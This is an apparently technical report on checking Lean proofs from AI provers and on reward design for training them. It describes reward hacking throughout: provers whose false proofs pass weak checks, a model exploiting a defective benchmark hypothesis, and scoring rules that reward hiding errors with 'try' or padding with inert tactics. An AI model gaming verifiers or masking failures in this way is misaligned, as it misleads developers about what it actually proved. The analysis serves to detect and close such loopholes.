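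If the program only searches the output of `#print axioms` for `sorryAx`, it will accept DeepSeek's false proofs, because the unknown-constant message doesn't contain that word. It should require a list of axioms and check that every one is permitted. Zhu found a bug in Lean 4.19.0 that could make the command report no axioms for a theorem whose proof contained `sorry` and a stray universe variable. Lean did log an error in that case, so a program that reads both the log and the list of axioms would have caught both bugs.

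Finally, a separate checker should confirm the proof. The usual choice is `lean4checker`, which runs the compiled theorems through the kernel again. This catches scripts that tamper with the environment to insert a theorem the kernel never checked. Rute calls it the gold standard in general, but it missed DeepSeek's false proofs because Lean had not saved the theorem for it to check. Lean's developers also fixed a bug in the kernel itself in 2026. A checker with a separately written kernel gives some protection against such bugs.

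| Check | DeepSeek's false proofs in Lean 4.9.0 |
|---|---|
| No errors or `sorry` warnings in the log | missed |
| The theorem exists | caught |
| The statement matches the original | caught, because there is no statement to compare |
| Only permitted axioms | caught, if the program requires a list of axioms |
| `lean4checker` alone | missed |

Some tools combine several of these checks. Rob Lewis wrote an autograder for students' homework that compares each submission with a reference file from the instructor. He and Morrison tested it on the short example above. It reported that the theorem was missing in Lean 4.9.0 and that the proof contained `sorry` in Lean 4.15.0.

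The Lean community has since released comparator, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe as a trusted evaluator that allows only a conservative set of axioms and rejects `native_decide`. They list the `apply?` bug among the problems comparator does not address. This is surprising because any tool that looks up the submitted theorem by name should notice that the theorem is missing. Developers who still use an affected version of Lean can check this by running comparator on the short example before relying on it.

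Upgrading Lean removes known bugs, but it also breaks old proofs. When one participant in Jiang's thread moved DeepSeek's roughly 440 miniF2F solutions to Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly because Mathlib's contributors had renamed lemmas. Developers therefore have a reason to stay with an old version, and if they do, the checks have to work in that version.

The extra checks take time, but a proof with a logged error has already failed, so the program only needs to run them on proofs with no logged errors. On hard theorems, such proofs are a small share of all attempts.

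### What the 2026 audits found

Vamshi and Yang ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled in their experiments with three provers and four benchmarks. No compiled proof from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B or a 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover depended on `sorryAx`. The same was true of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on miniF2F and two physics benchmarks, but on PutnamBench the audit removed a large share of its successes.

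| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Independent whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, which adds these theorems to the environment and should warn about them, so the lost messages of version 4.9.0 can't explain why the proofs initially passed. Their first filter looked for `sorry`, probably in the text of the script. The proofs likely passed because a script that uses `apply?` doesn't contain that word.

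The tree search produced more false proofs than independent sampling did. Vamshi and Yang don't claim that the search caused this, but it plausibly could have. If false proofs count as compiling, the search will favour the plans that produce them.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited the problems themselves, running automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. They got 4,833 warnings, most of which only point to a possible mistake, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. In 398 cases, the checks produced definite evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or an unsound axiom. Half of these came from axiom problems in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own benchmark. Many of the versions overlap, so the totals count some problems several times. An early Lean 4 version of miniF2F had 13 confirmed defects, while a corrected version from the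 company Harmonic had none.

Such defects can make a correct verdict worthless. In an early version of a problem from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, one hypothesis said that a repeating sequence has no period shorter than N. The author forgot to exclude zero, which Lean counts as a period of every sequence, so the hypothesis could never be true. Anything can be proved from a false hypothesis. A participant in Jiang's thread reported that DeepSeek's revised paper includes a proof in which the model exploited this. All four checks would accept that proof because it does prove the statement in the file.

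Defects can also make problems impossible to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two provers 20 problems with confirmed defects, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. In training, a binary reward provides no signal on an impossible theorem because every attempt fails, but a graded reward would still rank the failed attempts and teach the model to prefer some of them.

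### The verdict comes before the grade

Graded rewards make a wrong verdict more likely to do damage, because they usually depend on the error log. A script that uses `sorry` or `apply?` for every difficult step can produce no errors. A rule that counts errors would rank it above every honest attempt that failed, even if the program correctly marked the proof as unfinished.

Developers should therefore get a sound verdict before computing a graded reward. A proof that passes all four checks gets the reward for success, and only proofs that have definitely failed get a graded reward. Grading needs a separate rule for proofs that depend on `sorryAx`, because the absence of errors doesn't show how much of the theorem they prove.

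## What common scoring rules pay for hiding an error

Once the training program detects that a proof has failed, a graded reward must give the failure a score. Developers can base this score on the number of errors in the log, a count weighted by error type, how far the script got before the first error, or the number of goals left open. Whether a model gains by hiding an error depends on which measure they choose.

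The five failed proofs of the theorem `powers` are a useful test of scoring rules because none of them closes any of its goals, so they should all get the same score. Each proof splits the claim into three goals and tries to close one with an invented lemma, one with `linarith`, and one with a hypothesis of the wrong type. The plain version logs all three errors, while the others use `try` or `first` to hide some or all of them. The reward values here are illustrations unless they come from a named paper, and a finished proof always earns 1.

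### Binary rewards and error counts

A binary reward ignores the log of a failed proof:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proof succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

All five versions score 0, so adding `try` to a proof that fails anyway leaves its score unchanged.

The simplest graded reward deducts a fixed amount for each of the E errors in the log:

$$R = -0.1 \, E$$

The plain version scores −0.3. The version with `try` inside each bullet also scores −0.3, because each bullet produces an unsolved-goals error instead of the specific error. Without the bullets, the same three `try` lines leave a single unsolved-goals error and score −0.1. One `try` around the whole proof has the same effect.

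A single `try` can also lower the score. Suppose a model writes the three tactics without bullets and puts `linarith` first. `linarith` throws an error, Lean abandons the block, and the log contains one error. If the model adds `try` to that line only, Lean continues. It logs an error for the invented lemma, fills that goal with a placeholder and then stops at the type mismatch, so the score falls from −0.1 to −0.2. If the model also adds `try` to the line with the invented lemma, only the type mismatch is logged and the score returns to −0.1. Hiding errors therefore raises the score most in scripts where Lean would otherwise recover from several errors, such as proofs with many bullets, which are often the better organised ones.

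An even easier way to score −0.1 is to submit only `skip`, which leaves one unsolved-goals error. No failed proof can score higher under this rule unless it uses a placeholder such as `sorry`.

Dividing the number of errors by the number of tactics rewards the model for adding tactics that do nothing, although it seems fairer to long proofs. The plain version has three errors in four tactics, or 0.75 per tactic. If the model adds six lines of `skip` before the first bullet, the rate drops to 0.3.

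Models can learn this kind of padding quickly. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small language model had to name a minimal set of sufficient features, and an exact verifier checked its answers. The first reward gave more weight to including the necessary features than to leaving out the others. Within 25 training steps, the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average number of surplus features rose from 0.5 to 2, while the reward rose by only 0.012. The verifier made no mistakes, so the cause was the formula that turned its results into a reward. A reward formula can cause the same problem with Lean, however reliable Lean's verdicts are.

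### Weights for different errors

Some errors seem worse than others. An invented lemma suggests that the model doesn't know the library, while an unsolved goal may mean that it made a good start and stopped too early. A developer might therefore give each type of error its own weight and deduct the total:

$$R = -\sum_{e} w_{\mathrm{type}(e)}$$

Suppose a scoring rule subtracts 0.20 for an unknown identifier, 0.15 for a type mismatch, 0.10 for a failed `linarith` call and 0.05 for an unsolved-goals error. The plain version scores −0.45. Putting `try` in each bullet raises the score to −0.15, although the number of errors is the same. Removing the bullets as well raises it to −0.05.

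This rule rewards even a single `try`. Inside a bullet, `try` replaces a specific error of weight w with an unsolved-goals error of weight u, so the score rises by w − u. Lowering u to be more lenient towards unfinished proofs therefore increases what a model gains by making a broken proof look unfinished.

Raising u to 0.25, above the other weights, lowers the version with `try` in each bullet to −0.75, well below the plain version's −0.45. But the version without bullets still beats the plain version, at −0.25. The larger u would also penalize a model more for honestly stopping when it runs out of ideas than for ending with a hopeless `linarith`.

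The order of alternatives in `first` also affects the score, because only the error from the last one reaches the log. The version with `first` has three type mismatches in its log and scores −0.45. It would score −0.30 with `linarith` last and −0.60 with the invented lemma last, although the same nine failures occur each time.

Weighted rules can work well if they start from a fixed list of things to prove. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Nagini, a verifier for Python. Each verifier derives statements to prove, called proof obligations, from the program and its specification, then reports the ones it could not prove.

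Ma and colleagues sort the obligations into categories, such as postconditions (what must hold when the program ends) and safety (for example, staying within the bounds of an array). Before the model starts, they count the obligations N_c in each category c. If the verifier reports e_c failures in that category, the score is

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

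where the sums cover only the categories that the problem uses. When the model writes both the code and the proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety has weight 0.5. Suppose a program has two postconditions and four safety obligations, and one of each fails. Then r is 0.5 for postconditions and 0.75 for safety, and Ω is about 0.58.

Because the counts are fixed in advance, a model can't improve its score by setting easier obligations. Code that doesn't compile would still get a perfect Ω of 1, because it produces no reports of failed obligations, so Ma and colleagues set its Ω to 0. A fully verified program gets a bonus of 2, which puts it well above any partial proof, and a separate check heavily penalises code that makes the verifier assume what it should prove.

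The results are good evidence for graded rewards. Training with a graded reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, when the model had to write both code and proof. With a binary reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached only 71.0%. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the groups in which every attempt fails. When the model only had to add the proof to working code, the two rewards produced much closer scores, 76.7% and 75.2%.

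Developers can't simply copy this formula for Lean. A Lean theorem starts as a single goal, and the later goals depend on the tactics the model chooses, so there is no list of obligations to count beforehand. A missing error message can mean that a tactic worked, that it never ran, or that a combinator caught its failure.

### How far the script gets

A rule can also reward the part of a script that comes before the first error. If the script has N tactics and k of them come before that error, the score is

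$$R = \frac{k}{N}$$

In practice, a developer would multiply this by a number below 1 so that no failed proof could match a finished one. Kim and Yun's tactic-by-tactic reward also depends on the first error.

The plain version of `powers` has four tactics, and the error is in the second, so its share is 0.25. In the version with `first`, Lean reports the error at the last alternative. Three tactics come before it, so the share is 0.75, even though two of those three failed on every goal.

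The score for an unsolved-goals error depends on where the developer places the error. If it is placed at `by`, where Lean reports it, the version with three `try` lines and no bullets scores 0, so suppression lowers the score. If it is placed at the end of the block, the same version scores 1, so `try` turns one of the lowest-scoring failures into one with the highest possible score.

Leaving the error at `by` is safer against suppression but scores honest unfinished proofs too low. A model that writes three useful tactics and stops with one goal open gets a share of 0. If it adds a `linarith` that fails, Lean reports the error there instead and the share rises to 0.75, so the model would learn to end unfinished proofs with a failing tactic.

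Inert tactics are also a problem here. Adding ten lines of `skip` before the first error raises the plain version's share from 1/4 to 11/14, or about 0.79.

Researchers have used similar rules outside formal proofs. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) rewards the part of a language model's reasoning before its first mistake. In the paper's theoretical model, a "good prefix" is a series of steps that can lead to the correct answer, which is a much stronger condition than the absence of a logged error. A Lean script can begin with a valid tactic that makes the goal unprovable, or with a dozen failures inside `try`, and Lean will report no error in that part.

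### Counting the goals that remain

Open goals seem a better measure of progress than error messages, because catching an error doesn't close a goal. With g goals left, a simple rule is

$$R = -0.1 \, g$$

But the goals are hard to count because Lean closes the goal of a failed bullet with a placeholder. A program that checks for open goals at the end of the script will find none in the plain version and three in the version with `try` and no bullets. The plain version then scores 0 and the version with `try` scores −0.3, so this rule would reward a model for not suppressing its errors.

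If the program counts every goal closed by a placeholder as open, four of the five versions have three goals left and score −0.3. Adding `try` to a single failing tactic now leaves the score unchanged. The version with one `try` around everything scores −0.1, because Lean undoes the `refine` line along with the rest and only the original goal remains. The rule penalizes splitting a theorem into parts, although that is often the right first step.

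Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, tested a reward that scores each tactic by the share of open goals it removes:

$$R_{\text{state change}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{g_{\text{after}}}{g_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

A tactic that closes the only goal scores 1, and one that closes one of four goals scores 0.25. The `refine` line scores 0 because the formula never gives a negative score. A failed tactic inside `try` also scores 0, because it leaves the goals unchanged.

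Ji and colleagues gave this reward only to finished proofs, so it offered no benefit for hiding errors in failed ones. Their model solved 67.2% of the 244 miniF2F test problems with the extra reward and 68.4% with a plain reward for success or failure, a difference of about three problems. It solved 69.2% with a reward based on the number of tactics. As printed, the formula for this second reward gives longer proofs a higher reward, although Ji and colleagues describe shorter proofs as better. If they used it in that form, it would reward finished proofs for containing inert tactics.

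The table shows the scores of all five versions. The goal count treats placeholders as open goals. The first error has two columns: one shows the share when the developer leaves unsolved-goals errors where Lean reports them, and the other shows the share when the developer moves them to the end of their block.

| Version | Binary | Error count | Weighted types | First error, as reported | First error, moved | Goals left |
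|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bullets | 0 | −0.3 | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.3 |
| `try` in each bullet | 0 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| `try` without bullets | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| `<;>` with `first` | 0 | −0.3 | −0.45 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.3 |
| One `try` around the proof | 0 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 | 1 | −0.1 |

### Small penalties in a group of failures

A difference of 0.2 between two failed proofs can do harm even when success is worth 1, because GRPO standardises rewards within each group of attempts before using them. When every attempt in a group fails, the only differences left to rescale are those between failures.

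Suppose a model makes four attempts at a theorem and the reward is the error count. Three attempts log three errors each and score −0.3. The fourth makes the same mistakes but hides them with `try`, so it scores −0.1. The mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.087. The suppressed attempt gets an advantage of

$$\frac{-0.1 - (-0.25)}{0.087} \approx +1.73$$

and each of the others gets about −0.58. Training therefore makes the suppressed proof more likely, although it is no better than the rest.

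Making the penalties smaller doesn't help. If the developer divides them all by 100, the rewards are −0.003 three times and −0.001 once. The standard deviation also shrinks by a factor of 100, so the advantages stay the same, except for a slight change from the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.0001, for example, the suppressed attempt's advantage would be about 1.55 instead of 1.73.

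The result changes if one attempt succeeds. With rewards of 1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.3, the successful proof gets about +1.71, the suppressed failure gets −0.32, and the other two failures get −0.69 each. Training now discourages the suppressed failure, but less than the other two. Smaller penalties do help in such a group, because the success determines most of the standard deviation.

| Rewards of the four attempts | Advantage of the suppressed failure | Advantage of each plain failure |
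|---|---|---|
| −0.1, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −0.001, −0.003, −0.003, −0.003 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 (binary) | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.32 | −0.69 |
| 1, −0.001, −0.003, −0.003 | −0.574 | −0.579 |

The effect grows with the size of the group. If one of G attempts scores higher than the rest, which all score the same, its advantage is the square root of G − 1, however small the difference in reward. In a group of 32, that is about 5.6. A failed proof that scores slightly above 31 others because it hides errors therefore gets the same advantage as a correct proof among 31 equal failures, and training pushes equally hard towards either one.

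The benefit of hiding errors shrinks as more attempts do it. If m of the G attempts hide their errors and all m get the same score, each has an advantage of √((G − m)/m). This is 1.73 for 8 of 32 attempts and 1 for 16 of 32. Once every attempt hides its errors, the rewards are equal, so the advantage is zero and the graded reward no longer serves its purpose of distinguishing between failures.

Developers can also leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The advantages in the first group would then be +0.15 and −0.05, and smaller penalties would bring them closer to zero. Zhang and colleagues tried this variant with their binary reward and found that training went much as it did with GRPO.

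### Why hard theorems matter most

Groups with no successful proof are most common on hard theorems, so the incentive to hide errors is strongest where developers most want a graded reward.

Some training set-ups avoid these groups. Ji and colleagues drop every group in which all attempts fail or all succeed, and train only on theorems that the model initially proved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. Such filters remove the cases in which a suppressed failure gets a positive advantage only because no attempt succeeded. They also remove the groups that made the difference in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

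A model can learn to hide errors without intending to, and without any concept of an error log or a reward. Provers already write `try`, `first` and `<;>` because these combinators help them finish proofs, so some failed attempts in a group will hide more errors than others by chance. If those attempts score higher, training makes their text more likely, and the next group will probably contain more attempts like them.

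This suggests that a model's existing habits influence which loopholes it will exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, using language models to judge ordinary maths answers rather than Lean proofs. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that contains only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The researchers wanted to predict which of these flaws a model would exploit first.

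They based their prediction on what they call exposure. For each pattern, they measured how often the model produced it before training and how often the judge wrongly accepted it, then multiplied the two rates. A pattern is therefore harmless if the model never writes it or the judge always rejects it.

The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. By itself, it produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares so that every pattern appeared at every level. In the main experiment, they did 36 training runs with seven judges. Each run had 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step.

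The model began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 runs, and in all 12 it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right pattern in only 6 of those runs, and the model's initial habits alone in 2. Six further runs used just two added patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictions, and exposure was correct in all six.

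Exposure was worse at predicting what happened after the first exploit. In some runs, the dominant pattern was later replaced by another that the judge accepted more often. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. Their predictions were right in three, but when they blocked the pattern a model had exploited, the model just exploited a different one.

Lyu and colleagues calculated that an accepted exploit gets about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, because fewer other answers in its group earn a reward. The results also support this calculation. The hard problems were those the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. The model exploited the judges in 12 of the 21 runs that used hard problems and added patterns, and in none of the runs on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources,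 so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

This result may not carry over to Lean, because the study used one small model, a known list of patterns and artificially raised starting rates. Fooling the judge also earns the full reward, while hiding an error in a Lean proof only makes the penalty slightly smaller. But the patterns in the study were so rare that the model never exploited them in the runs without added examples. Combinators are an ordinary part of Lean proofs, so rarity is probably much less of a barrier to error suppression. If 5% of failed attempts hide errors and 60% of those score above their group's average, a training step with 256 failed attempts would reward about eight that hide errors. These percentages are illustrative, and developers would need to measure them for their own prover.

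### When a fallback deserves a higher score

Hiding an error and making progress can go together. In this example, the model isn't sure which tactic will work, so it lists two:

```lean
theorem bounds (x : ℝ) (h : x = 2) :
    x < 3 ∧ x^2 < 5 ∧ x < 4 := by
  refine ⟨?_, ?_, ?_⟩ <;>
  first
    | exact h
    | linarith
```

`exact h` fails on all three goals, and `first` hides each failure. `linarith` then proves x < 3 and x < 4 but fails on x² < 5, and that failure is the only error in the log. A plain script that used `exact h` in three bullets would log three errors and prove nothing. An error count gives the fallback script −0.1 and the plain script −0.3. The fallback script deserves the better score because it proves two of the goals.

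If the model adds `norm_num [h]` as a third alternative, that tactic replaces x with 2 in the remaining goal and proves it. The finished proof scores 1, although Lean caught four errors along the way. A rule that punished every masked error would discourage the model from writing this proof.

Under an error count, `skip` on its own also scores −0.1, even though it leaves the whole theorem as an open goal and the two-tactic fallback leaves only x² < 5.

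## Tactic-by-tactic rewards in training experiments

Kim and Yun trained two provers with a binary reward for the whole proof plus a score for each tactic, and both became slightly better at proving theorems. But the tactic scores depend on the error log, so a model may still be able to raise its scores by hiding errors.

### How each tactic gets its score

Lean turns a script into a syntax tree. Kim and Yun's training program collects the tactics in the tree and sorts them by where they start, which puts them in the order the model wrote them. It then looks for the first tactic with an error. If that is tactic number j, tactic number k gets the score

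$$\varphi(T_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the proof succeeds} \\ d_1 = -0.05 & \text{if the proof fails and } k < j \\ d_2 = -0.10 & \text{if the proof fails and } k \ge j \end{cases}$$

A tactic after the first error gets −0.10 even if Lean found nothing wrong with it. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after an error continues a proof that has already gone wrong. This makes sense for a series of steps on one goal, but it makes less sense for bullets, because Lean recovers from a failed bullet and the next one may prove its own goal yet still get −0.10.

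The program then subtracts a baseline, the share of attempts in the group that succeeded, from each score. This penalizes failures more on theorems that the model usually proves. The program adds the adjusted score to the advantage from the binary reward, but only at the first token of each tactic. Kim and Yun chose the first token because it usually names the tactic, such as `intro` or `apply`, and so determines what the proof does next.

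They used groups of four attempts. The table shows the advantages when none or one of the four succeeds.

| Successes | Tactic | From the binary reward | From the tactic score | Total at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | before the first error | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0 of 4 | at or after the first error | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 of 4 | in a failed proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
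| 1 of 4 | in a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| 1 of 4 | in the finished proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |

Kim and Yun apply group standardisation to the binary reward but not to the tactic scores. This matters most when every attempt fails, because a difference of 0.05 between two failures' tactic scores stays at 0.05, whereas group standardisation could turn it into an advantage greater than 1.

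### Small gains on two benchmarks

The two provers, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, each have 7 billion parameters. STP-Lean comes from a project where a model invents conjectures and then tries to prove them. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 produced poor proofs during reinforcement learning at first, so Kim and Yun fine-tuned it on 500,000 proofs from the STP project before starting again.

The reinforcement learning used 10,000 examples drawn at random from the project's 3.26 million. The models wrote proofs of up to 1,024 tokens without first reasoning in ordinary language. Lean had 15 seconds to check each proof. Training took less than a day on four graphics processors.

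Kim and Yun tested the models on the 244 test problems of miniF2F and on ProofNet, whose test set has 186 problems from undergraduate textbooks. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved at least once in 32 or 64 attempts, with the standard deviation.

| Model and reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean before training | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
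| STP-Lean, binary reward | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| STP-Lean, binary and tactic rewards | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek before training | 54.9 ± 0.7 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 16.8 ± 0.3 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| DeepSeek, binary reward | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 16.8 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, binary and tactic rewards | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

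Adding tactic rewards improved on the binary reward in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. The gains are small, at most 1.4 percentage points (about three miniF2F problems), and several are no larger than the standard deviations. All the results come from the final version of each model, so the standard deviations probably measure variation across repeated tests of one trained model. Results from a second training run might differ by more.

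Tactic rewards alone worked less well for STP-Lean. It solved 56.8 ± 0.6% of miniF2F and 17.9 ± 0.8% of ProofNet in 64 attempts, no better than before training. Kim and Yun explain that tactic scores give plenty of feedback but no overall aim, so training settles too early. The DeepSeek model did better with tactic rewards alone, solving 57.8 ± 1.0% of miniF2F in 64 attempts, the same as with both rewards.

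### Which parts of the rule mattered

Kim and Yun also trained STP-Lean with one part of the method changed at a time.

| Version | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 17.4 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| −0.10 for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7 ± 0.2 | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
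| −0.50 from the first error on | 57.0 ± 0.4 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 17.6 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.8 |
| No baseline | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 17.9 ± 0.3 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |
| Score on every token of the tactic | 56.3 ± 0.6 | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
| Score on the last token | 56.7 ± 0.9 | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.2 ± 0 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |

Without first-error propagation, a later tactic gets −0.10 only if it has its own error. Results were 0.7 to 1.2 points lower on all four measures. Kim and Yun call this difference significant, but it amounts to only one or two problems on either benchmark.

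The version that gives every tactic −0.10 is the most interesting one for error suppression because it makes d₁ equal to d₂. The score of a failed proof then no longer depends on where its errors are or whether Lean logged any, so hiding an error gains nothing. Even so, this version solved slightly more of miniF2F than the full method in 32 attempts and slightly less in 64. On ProofNet it was about one point worse, or roughly two problems.

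It also beat the plain binary reward on miniF2F, by 2 points with 32 attempts and 0.8 points with 64. These differences are too small to be conclusive, but some of the benefit of tactic rewards may come from putting extra weight on the tokens that name tactics rather than from the error log. If so, a developer could keep much of that benefit without rewarding a model for a cleaner log.

### What hiding an error is worth

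Suppose a failed proof has ten tactics and the first error is at tactic 4. The first three tactics get −0.05 each and the other seven get −0.10 each, for a total of −0.85. If the model puts `try` around tactic 4, and the training program marks no other tactic as an error, all ten get −0.05. The total rises to −0.50, although the proof is no closer to completion.

But the goal that tactic 4 failed to close may still be open when the script ends. Lean then reports an unsolved-goals error at the main `by`, which comes before all ten tactics and doesn't belong to any of them. How the training program handles this error greatly affects the results.

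| Proof | Treatment of the unsolved-goals error | Tactics with −0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error at tactic 4 | none to treat | 4 to 10 | −0.85 |
| Masked error | attached to no tactic | none | −0.50 |
| Masked error | attached to the last tactic | 10 | −0.55 |
| Masked error | placed at `by`, before tactic 1 | 1 to 10 | −1.00 |

Hiding the error raises the reward in the two middle cases and lowers it by 0.15 in the last one. Kim and Yun don't specify how they match this error to a tactic. But they describe a tactic that runs without an error as a verified step even if goals remain open, which suggests that they don't attach the error to any tactic. Attaching it to `by` would remove the reward for hiding errors but also give the lowest score to unfinished proofs that don't hide them.

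The result can also depend on where the failure is. If tactic 4 is inside the `by` block of a `have` line, Lean reports the unsolved goal at that inner `by`, which is part of the `have` tactic. Suppose `have` is tactic 3, and the program attaches each error to the innermost tactic that contains it. Hiding the error in tactic 4 then moves the first error to tactic 3 and lowers the sum from −0.85 to −0.90, even under a rule that ignores unsolved goals at the main `by`.

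For a failed proof with N tactics and its first visible error at tactic j, the sum is

$$-0.10\,N + 0.05\,(j - 1)$$

Hiding an error therefore raises the sum by 0.05 for every tactic between it and the next visible error. If tactic 8 also fails, hiding the failure at tactic 4 raises the sum only to −0.65. Each inert tactic, such as `skip`, before the first error lowers the sum by 0.05, whereas it would raise the score under a rule that rewards the share of tactics before the error.

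These sums are only illustrations, because the training program never adds up the scores. Each score affects one token, and the program averages over all the tokens in an attempt, so a single tactic counts for less in a long proof. The program also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.

The first-token rule causes a problem with `try linarith` because it assigns the credit to `try`. Suppose all four attempts fail, two using `try` at this step and two calling `linarith` directly. The `try` token gets −0.05 and the `linarith` token gets −0.10. Training discourages both, but discourages `linarith` twice as strongly. Since the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1, this can make `try` more likely.

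The pressure would be greater if each tactic also got credit for the tactics after it. Kim and Yun tested a version like this, using returns, as they are known in reinforcement learning. If the program simply adds up the scores from tactic 4 onwards, the visible error gives −0.70 and the masked one −0.35, so `try` gains 0.35 instead of 0.05. Kim and Yun rejected returns for another reason, unstable training. With returns, STP-Lean solved 57.5 ± 0.2% of miniF2F in 64 attempts, compared with 59.2 ± 0.5% for the full method.

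Their rule for slow proofs could also teach a model to favor slow failures. When a proof exceeds the 15-second limit, its binary reward and all its tactic scores are 0. If every attempt in a group fails, 0 is better than the −0.05 or −0.10 that the other failures get for each tactic. Their prompts also switch off Lean's own limit on how long a proof can run, so only the 15-second limit stops slow proofs. The time limit does encourage short proofs, and 15 seconds gave the best overall results of the four limits they tried. Giving timed-out proofs the same −0.10 as other failures would remove the incentive to fail slowly.

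### Why a masked error breaks the theory

Kim and Yun support their scores with an argument about a proof's chance of success. Let s_t be the proof after t tactics, and let V(s_t) be the probability that the model will complete it. They assume that a single error makes success impossible. If q(s) is the probability that the next tactic after s produces no error, then

$$V(s_t) = \prod_{k > t} q(s_{k-1})$$

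where the product runs over the remaining tactics. Suppose there are three left, and each has an 80% chance of producing no error. V is then 0.8³, or about 0.51. It rises to 0.64 after the next tactic works, then to 0.8, and finally to 1. If a tactic fails along the way, V drops to 0 and stays there. The tactic scores have the same order, with finished proofs at the top, then tactics before an error, then tactics after one.

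The assumption is reasonable for logged errors, because Lean won't accept a proof that has one. But when an error is masked, the tactic fails and Lean logs nothing, so by this calculation V still rises from 0.51 to 0.64. If the proof depended on that tactic to close a goal, and no later tactic can close it, the real probability is 0. Setting V to 0 after every masked error would also be wrong, because `first` can catch a failure and then close the goal with its next alternative, and the log alone doesn't show which case occurred.

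The formula also does not account for open goals. A script containing only `skip` never produces a tactic error, so V would be 1 from the start.

Kim and Yun give an example of a related problem from their own trained model. The theorem comes from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad and concerns all functions on the integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, which failed because it can't reason about an unknown function. The call to `omega` got −0.10, but the substitutions got only −0.05 each. The substitutions were logically valid but useless for the proof, and Kim and Yun acknowledge that their rule doesn't account for this.

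They also connect their scores to potential-based reward shaping, a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which strategies are best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this property in 1999. Each state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount on later rewards. If γ is 1, the extra rewards along a path add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Suppose every path starts at the same state and ends at a potential of 0. The total is then the same for all of them, so no path can gain from the extra rewards.

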